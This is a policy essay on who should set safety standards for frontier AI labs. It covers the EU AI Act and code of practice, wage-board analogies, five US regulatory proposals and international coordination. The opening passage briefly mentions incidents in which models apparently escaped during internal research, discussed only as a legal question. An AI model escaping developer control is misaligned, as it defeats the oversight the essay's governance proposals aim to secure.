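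The Commission can answer with Article 55 of the Act, which requires developers to deal with risks that arise while they are developing a model, as well as risks from its sale or use. The reference to development would be almost pointless if the exemption removed everything that happens before release. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) had already warned academics not to rely too heavily on the exemptions.

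A court could reconcile the two passages by deciding that a company must manage the risks of developing any model it sells in the EU, but that the law does not cover models kept for internal use. The outcome might then depend on whether the models that escaped were already on sale or went on sale later. A lab could also keep its most dangerous model for internal use and have no obligations to the Commission for that model.

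The code is clearer than the Act on this point. Its signatories promise to manage systemic risk throughout a model's life, including before release, and their safety frameworks must account for models still in development. OpenAI and Anthropic both made that promise. But the code helps developers meet their existing obligations "without creating new ones", as quoted in the law firm Paul, Weiss's *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*. If the courts read the exemption broadly, nobody will be able to enforce the labs' promise about internal testing.

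### What the drafting achieved and what the statute did

Most of the pressure on the labs came from the AI Act. Before the chairs began drafting, legislators had already set the labs' duties, the date those duties would apply and the size of the fines. The duties also made signing attractive, because a lab that didn't sign would have had to justify its own methods to the same regulator. The drafting process supplied the list of risks, the reporting deadlines and the rule on outside evaluators. The companies also used the process to soften the text.

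The record on industry capture is mixed. The labs accepted outside evaluators and reporting deadlines that American legislators had failed to impose or had left looser. The companies got their way mainly on discrimination and copyright. On copyright, for example, a duty to carry out "due diligence" on other people's datasets became a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information. This difference may have arisen because specialists in severe risks wrote the safety chapter themselves, while campaigners for artists or minorities had to persuade the drafters. The safety clauses may also have required less new work from the leading labs, which already tested for weapons and hacking risks.

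The safety chapter also leaves the labs to decide how much systemic risk is acceptable, which is the most important decision. Each signatory writes and justifies its own criteria, much as it does under SB 53, although the AI Office can challenge them. Only the signatories set up the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs and which works out how to apply the code consistently. Campaigners and academics share a separate Advisory Forum with business, so they could again be absent when the details are settled.

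The chairs finished the code quickly, in nine months, compared with almost 41 for the EU's first AI standard and 97 for each of OSHA's negotiated rules. They could do this because they did not need anyone's agreement. The Act's timetable also helped, because the duties would apply in August 2025 even if the code wasn't ready, and this time the EU did not move the date. Revising the code may be harder. The chairs suggested a review about every two years, with emergency updates in very rare cases. If AI capabilities double every four months, they grow 64-fold between reviews. The code partly allows for this by requiring "state-of-the-art" methods without naming them, but this also leaves labs and inspectors more to disagree about.

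The EU's fines can be large enough to deter a large company. The lab in the skipped-test example would need to fear a fine of more than $250 million, and the EU can fine a company up to 3% of its turnover, which exceeds that amount once turnover passes about $8.3 billion. Enforcement is weaker at detecting violations. An open letter to EU leaders in November, which Uuk summarises, pointed out that the most demanding obligations rely on what developers declare about themselves. Its signatories, who included three think tanks, two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, asked the EU to build the capacity to check evaluation results and claims about computing power. They also wanted the Commission to be ready to use all its powers, including testing models itself, fining their developers and taking models off the market.

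## Proposed standard-setting bodies for AI labs, and who would sit on them

The labs had leverage over the EU's code of practice because they could refuse to sign it, and unions have leverage over workplace rules because their members can stop work. Most people who would suffer in an AI catastrophe have nothing comparable to withhold from a lab, and many will never buy anything from one.

### Who could speak for people exposed to AI risk

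Six groups might take the place that unions hold in workplace bargaining. The ratings in the table are rough judgements.

| Group | Expertise | Mandate | Power to impose costs on a lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab employees | Very high | None from the public | High if many leave at once |
| Trade unions | High on jobs, low on catastrophic risk | From their members | Low, since few lab staff belong to one |
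| Safety groups | High in a few organisations | From donors and supporters | Mostly bad publicity |
| Insurers | Low so far | From shareholders | High only if the law makes cover compulsory |
| Business customers | Moderate | From shareholders | High in total, but split among many firms |
| Governments | Uneven | From voters in one country | Very high |

Lab employees have already shown they can force a board to reverse a decision. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. The directors had a duty to put the company's mission ahead of profit, but many employees expected to sell shares in a deal that his firing endangered.

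Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a quieter kind of pressure, in which he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies then take more interest in the practice. This may work for practices that are easy to adopt, but competition seems to outweigh it for more demanding ones. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that it dropped a safety guarantee in early 2026 because unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

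American labour law would also limit what a union inside a lab could do. Employers must bargain over pay, hours and working conditions, but not over what they make and sell. Employees who strike only because a product endangers the public may lose their legal protection against dismissal.

Insurers have helped to raise minimum standards in computer security. Thomas credits them with getting companies to install software updates and require a second proof of identity at login, after decades in which cyber insurance achieved little. These precautions are old and well understood, but nobody has a similar list for a model that might escape human control. Private insurers also struggle to cover very large losses. According to Thomas, the American pool of nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, while a single airliner carries cover of $750 million to $2 billion.

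Safety groups have the opposite weakness. Some understand frontier models well, but no electorate can remove their leaders. Random selection could provide a different kind of mandate. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. A panel chosen like a jury could send delegates to a standards body and replace them every year, though its members would need paid experts to read the evidence.

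Governments have the clearest mandate and by far the most power. But they also buy the labs' products and want their own country's labs to lead, so their officials may not negotiate hard for the public. Governments also don't answer to people abroad, or to those who will live with the results decades from now.

### Three American boards for workers with weak unions

Fast-food and domestic workers in the United States rarely belong to a union that could bargain for them, so three governments appointed people to do so.

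New York moved fastest. State law lets the labour commissioner convene a wage board for an industry and then accept, change or reject its advice without a vote in the legislature. Governor Andrew Cuomo used this power in May 2015, after legislators had refused to raise the minimum wage as far as he wanted. The commissioner appointed three people: an official of the service workers' union SEIU, an internet entrepreneur to represent business, and the mayor of Buffalo to represent the public. Eleven weeks later they recommended $15 an hour at chains with at least 30 restaurants, when the state minimum was $8.75. The commissioner accepted the recommendation, and the National Restaurant Association challenged the order in court and lost.

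Nobody from a fast-food company sat on the wage board, which is partly why it worked quickly. A wage board can manage without the industry's knowledge because wages are easy to measure, but a board writing tests for frontier models could not easily manage without the labs' knowledge.

Seattle's city council created a Domestic Workers Standards Board in 2018. The mayor and council appoint most of its members, who include nannies, cleaners and people who hire them. The board can only make recommendations. It proposed letting a cleaner with several clients build up paid leave across all of them. The city paid for work on the idea but had not made it law by 2024. The ordinance that created the board also gave domestic workers a minimum wage and rest breaks, so the council's vote did more for them than the board's advice.

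California's Fast Food Council has more authority, though much less than legislators first intended. A 2022 law would have let a council raise wages to $22 and write rules on working conditions. Restaurant companies collected enough signatures to force a referendum, which suspended the law. Legislators responded with a bill to make the chains legally responsible for how their franchisees treated workers. In 2023 the companies agreed to drop the referendum in exchange for legislators dropping the liability bill, and a replacement statute set the wage at $20 from April 2024.

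The new council has nine voting members. Four represent restaurant companies and franchise owners, four represent workers, and one represents the public. The governor appoints seven and legislative leaders appoint the other two. The council can raise the wage each year by inflation or 3.5%, whichever is lower, but can only propose rules on working conditions to state agencies. Decisions need five votes, so if the public seat is empty, either side can block any decision. By late 2025 the council had not approved any raises. The $20 wage came from the bargain that created the council, when each side could still hurt the other.

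All three governments also acted under pressure from organised workers. Fast-food employees had been striking in New York since 2012 with money and staff from SEIU, and domestic workers' groups had campaigned in Seattle. An appointed board gave those campaigns a formal role. A government could appoint someone to represent the people exposed to AI risk, but no comparable movement would support that person if the labs refused to give way.

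### Five proposals in outline

Thomas, a law student at Harvard, wants Congress to set up a self-regulatory organisation for AI, an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members under government supervision. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that the government write the standards instead.

The policy analyst Dean Ball, who later worked on AI in the White House, proposed licensed private regulators in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier AI* (2025). In *Clean Slate for Worker Power* (2020), Block and Sachs made a general case for bargaining by sector, an approach unions could apply to AI at work. The fifth proposal is Amodei's November plan for federal legislation.

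| Design | Who writes the rule | Who can veto it | What binds a lab | Who enforces it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised self-regulation (Thomas) | A board of labs and independent directors | The supervising agency | Compulsory membership by statute | The industry body, then the agency | Proposal |
| Government standards (ARI) | A federal regulator | Nobody outside government, though courts can review emergency orders | Statute | Federal examiners, later joined by private verifiers | Proposal |
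| Licensed private regulators (Ball) | Private bodies | The government, by withdrawing a licence | The lab's choice to join | The private body, under government audit | Related law in California, study in Virginia |
| Sectoral bargaining (Block and Sachs) | Unions and employers | Either side, and the labour secretary | Nothing directly, since the agreement binds employers that use AI | Unions and labour officials | Not federal law, though some union contracts cover AI |
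| Amodei's plan | Congress, with the details left open | Congress and the president | Statute | Agencies or testers they license | Outline only |

None of the five proposed bodies gives people outside the labs and the government a veto over a safety standard for frontier models. By that measure, four are regulation with consultation. The other relies on bargaining between opposed interests, but it does not bind labs.

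### A FINRA for AI

FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Every firm that trades securities for the public must join. Industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve its rules. Minor changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Larger changes go through public comment first and often take a few months, whereas OSHA's significant standards took 93 months on average.

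In Thomas's version, a new federal agency would supervise the Frontier Model Forum, a voluntary body that includes every major American lab except xAI. Congress would make membership compulsory for labs above thresholds of computing power, revenue and research spending. For example, if a model scored above a set level on a test for help with biological weapons, the lab would have to run further safety tests and submit the results before release. If it released the model without doing so, the forum could suspend the model and fine the lab. The agency could go to court if the forum did nothing.

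Compulsory membership would address the main reason labs give for cutting corners, because no rival could gain by staying out. A statute could also protect labs from competition law when they agree on common rules. Updating tests within days would suit frontier models far better than the slower process of the EU's committees.

Industry control is the main danger. Every lab would have a seat on the board, and lab staff could sit on the technical committees that write audit rules. In the 1970s, ACGIH gave employees of Dow and DuPont responsibility for chemicals their own companies made, with poor results. FINRA's predecessor, the securities industry's own regulator, also failed to stop a practice that hurt customers. In 1994 researchers noticed that Nasdaq dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide.

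Thomas replies that labs already influence policy through private lobbying, and that a formal process would bring this into the open. The SEC responded to the Nasdaq scandal by requiring seats for the public, and it now requires a majority of independent directors. Thomas also argues that officials can watch a dozen labs much more closely than 3,000 brokers. But Norway's offshore regulator was watching the Goliat platform closely when it accepted Eni's word that the repairs were done. If a dozen labs sat on the board, an independent majority would require at least 13 more directors who understand frontier models and don't depend on a lab for work.

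The courts could limit the forum's powers too. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body might likewise have to wait for a review by the agency overseeing it before shutting down a lab, and a dangerous model could cause harm in the meantime.

### Government standards with independent checks

ARI accepts that the labs know most about their models and should have "real input" into the standards, but says that this is different from writing them. Its rules would cover developers that train a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spend at least $100 million a year on training. Each would publish a safety framework covering five kinds of risk, including automated AI research, which the drafters of the EU code dropped from their compulsory list. The regulator could add risks but not remove any, and each new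 edition of the standards would have to protect the public at least as well as the last.

Examiners would check whether a lab follows its own framework and whether that framework is good enough. Private verifiers could eventually help with the first check, but the government would always do the second itself. ARI bases this on the Federal Reserve, whose examiners supervise the largest banks continuously. Labs would also file confidential quarterly reports on how much of their research they had automated, and report any major change within four working days.

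If a danger arose that the standard-setters had not foreseen, named senior officials could order a lab to stop. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If it did, the halt would continue while the judges considered the case, up to a fixed limit. The government would need staff who could assemble substantial evidence within those 72 hours.

Those staff are the weak point in ARI's plan. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar criticism of a federal framework that would require CAISI to evaluate each model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a lab could go ahead if the evaluation ran past a deadline, so the requirement would be only as effective as CAISI's capacity allowed. ARI answers that its regulator would have dedicated funding and could pay more than normal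 government salaries. The small number of labs also helps. The institute itself says that with roughly five labs, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than assessments by a new private industry.

Private verifiers tend to please whoever pays them, and ARI's proposal addresses this convincingly. Labs would pay into a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one lab. Each risk would have two verifiers, one of which the government would eventually assign.

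In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues tested a similar arrangement on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. They compared factories that chose and paid their own auditors with factories whose auditors were randomly assigned, paid from a central fund and spot-checked. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and their factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it is unclear which mattered most. Sampling smoke is much easier than judging a safety framework, and spot checks only work if a second tester can get the right answer.

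ARI's expiry clause could undo some of this, because the scheme would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it. In the final year or two, a lab that disliked the standards would have a strong incentive to lobby Congress to delay renewal.

### Licensed private regulators

Under Ball's scheme, a government commission would license private bodies to set standards and certify labs. Labs could choose whether to join, and those that did would gain protection from lawsuits over harm caused by customers misusing their models. The bodies could specialise, compete and pay for experts whom governments struggle to hire.

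The standard-setting bodies could also compete for labs by being lenient. To prevent this, Ball proposes that the government could revoke a negligent body's licence, and every lab it had certified would then lose its legal protection. Member labs would therefore have a reason to choose a strict body and monitor one another. Thomas finds this unpersuasive if a body has only a few members, because there would be little peer pressure. Labs would also know that a government might hesitate to withdraw legal protection from half the industry over one lab's failure.

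Victims would lose the right to sue a certified lab for some kinds of harm. That right is worth little after a catastrophe that bankrupts the lab, but it matters after smaller accidents, which a large lab could easily pay for.

California has gone furthest towards this design. Fathom, a non-profit, sponsored SB 813, which directs the state to designate "independent verification organizations" that assess AI systems. The legislature passed it on 30 August 2026 (ISE Magazine, *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September, along with a measure that creates a state registry of AI auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). He published a plan for carrying out the laws on 18 November, according to Fathom (2026).

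Reports differ on how much the laws require of labs. Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks* describes SB 813's scheme as voluntary, while the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes audits as a requirement. Both could be right, since Newsom signed more than one measure. If SB 813's scheme is voluntary, its effect will depend on what labs gain by joining. The bill Thomas described in April allowed liability benefits but gave AI companies no direct role in setting the standards.

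In Virginia, a law that Governor Abigail Spanberger signed in April only directs a state commission to evaluate a framework for verification organisations. It passed 84 to 14 in one chamber and 40 to 0 in the other, according to Fathom (2026). Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* contrasts the law with the state's failed attempt in 2025 to regulate high-risk AI directly. Legislators evidently find it easier to agree on who should check AI companies than on what the companies must do. The new Illinois law may give verification organisations their first steady work, because it requires annual audits.

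### Bargaining over AI at work

Block and Sachs would let a union ask for sector-wide talks once it had 5,000 members in an industry or 10% of its workers, whichever was fewer. Employers and unions would bargain on a panel, and their agreement would bind every firm in the sector once the labour secretary approved it. Congress has not enacted this, but unions already bargain over AI in industries where they are strong. In 2023 Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days and won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI or treating its output as a writer's work.

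This is the only one of the five designs in which a party on the public's side can impose costs and be voted out by its members. But it covers how employers use AI, which doesn't prevent a model from helping someone build a weapon. Unions could try to influence the labs by negotiating contracts that let employers buy AI only from labs that meet a safety standard. In the United States this would be legally risky, because since 1959 federal law has banned most agreements in which an employer promises a union not to do business with another company. A clause that protected the union's own members from faulty AI tools would be more likely to be lawful.

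Sectoral bargaining could still help prepare for a wider negotiation. Unions that bargain over AI every few years would have to hire people who understand it, and those people could later sit on a body that negotiates with the labs. But unions would care more about jobs than about catastrophes, and might give up a safety test to get a limit on layoffs.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

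*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes Amodei's five principles for a federal law. Labs would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or started using one internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine every frontier model, and the government could block its training or release. Outside evaluators would work inside each lab. Labs would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Finally, the law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

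Anthropic has adopted part of this on its own. It now waits 14 days before letting a new model do research on improving future ones, and it has postponed training its next model from November to January. Amodei presents these as first steps and writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

David Sacks's charge that this is regulatory capture rests on fixed costs. VandeHei and Allen report him saying that the rules do "not work at all for the long tail of small custom models" that businesses now build. Suppose compliance costs every covered company $20 million a year. That is 0.4% of spending for a lab that spends $5 billion a year on training, but 20% for a company that has just reached ARI's threshold of $100 million. A company below the threshold pays nothing. A high threshold therefore answers most of Sacks's objection, but it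 would still burden a start-up that had just become large enough to be covered. Congress could fix that by charging fees in proportion to spending or by phasing in the duties.

Safety advocates counter that small models can also be dangerous, especially if anyone can download and modify them. A threshold that protects start-ups may also exempt some of these dangerous models.

Sacks's critics on the left share his suspicion for a different reason. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, faults President Trump for rejecting regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Several of Amodei's principles describe things Anthropic already does, so a law based on them would burden it less than its rivals. That is a reason to check the plan carefully, but it doesn't show the plan is bad, because a careful company and a self-interested one could propose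 the same rule. The blocking power, the waiting period and the industry-wide limit would all burden Anthropic too.

Anthropic's more detailed framework from June also has a rule against picking a lenient examiner. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*, each lab would have to hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to it, and its choice would be limited by a system of ratings and assignments. A company that wanted to control its examiners would have little reason to suggest this. But neither document includes a seat for the public, so people who disagreed with the result would have to persuade Congress.

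### An agency that does not negotiate

If none of the stand-ins for the public combines expertise, a mandate and power, it may be better for elected officials to decide without bargaining. A government can collect the evidence, hear everyone and issue a rule that no lab can veto, so it need not offer the labs concessions. Workers' experience in Seattle and California also suggests that legislation often achieves more than the boards it creates.

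In September, legislators including Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Representative Ro Khanna planned another that would ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). Neither proposal has become law.

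An agency that sets standards without negotiating them needs its own source of technical knowledge, and its policy can change with the government that controls it. ARI writes that the Trump administration is already regularly preventing frontier releases on "unspecified criteria". Labs can't prepare to meet criteria they haven't seen, and the public can't tell whether officials acted on a real danger or a political grudge. A later president might stop blocking models altogether. Published standards would reduce both problems. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving outside groups the right to see the evidence and sue, which would make it harder for an agency to quietly stop enforcing those standards.

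Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, says AI will be a top priority. But overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each house, and Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expects the administration to veto anything Congress passes. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may be willing to cooperate on safety. If Cohen is right, labs can refuse to bargain for another two years without much fear of a federal statute, and the pressure on them will have to come from the states, the courts and Europe.

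### The Manchester Compact and the missing Chinese labs

On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", under Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to step in when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI does good and stays out of the wrong hands.

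The last of these is too vague to enforce, but the second and third could become specific duties. Whether they do depends largely on the draft standards that Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham had spoken to Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind before the announcement and planned to speak to Altman. The government has announced no equivalent role for unions, consumer groups or countries outside the G20.

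Britain also has little leverage over the labs. It will seek this agreement before passing an AI law of its own, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the talks fail, labs operating in Britain would keep the freedom they have now. They would have more reason to help if Britain passed a law first and offered to replace it with an international standard. But that might also drive some of their work elsewhere, because Britain is a much smaller market than the EU or the United States.

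Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the effort needs both the United States and China to take part. Both belong to the G20, but the G20 works by consensus and its declarations have no legal force. But in 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, with its headquarters in Shanghai, and may prefer to negotiate there.

Chinese labs are missing from nearly all the designs above. They do not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and an American statute would barely apply to them. But in December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, made voluntary safety commitments through a domestic industry alliance. So getting Chinese labs to sign something may be easier than finding an inspector whom both the American and Chinese governments would admit.

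Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while continuing to deny it advanced chips. He welcomes a hotline that the White House has set up with China for reporting AI incidents. Coordination and export controls can coexist, since the United States signed nuclear arms treaties with the Soviet Union while restricting its access to Western technology. But China could reasonably ask why it should help slow a race that the export controls are meant to make it lose. An AI agreement would also be harder to verify, because the nuclear treaties relied on satellites to count missile silos, and satellite images can't show what a lab is training.

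The International Labour Organization, which seats employers and workers alongside governments, is one model for an AI standards body. Each country sends four delegates, two from the government, one from employers and one from workers, and each delegate votes independently. The conventions they adopt bind only countries that ratify them. When the Soviet Union rejoined in 1954, Western employers objected that its employer delegate was really another government official. An AI body that gave each country's labs and public their own seats would face the same dispute over China, and perhaps over any other country whose government chose those delegates.
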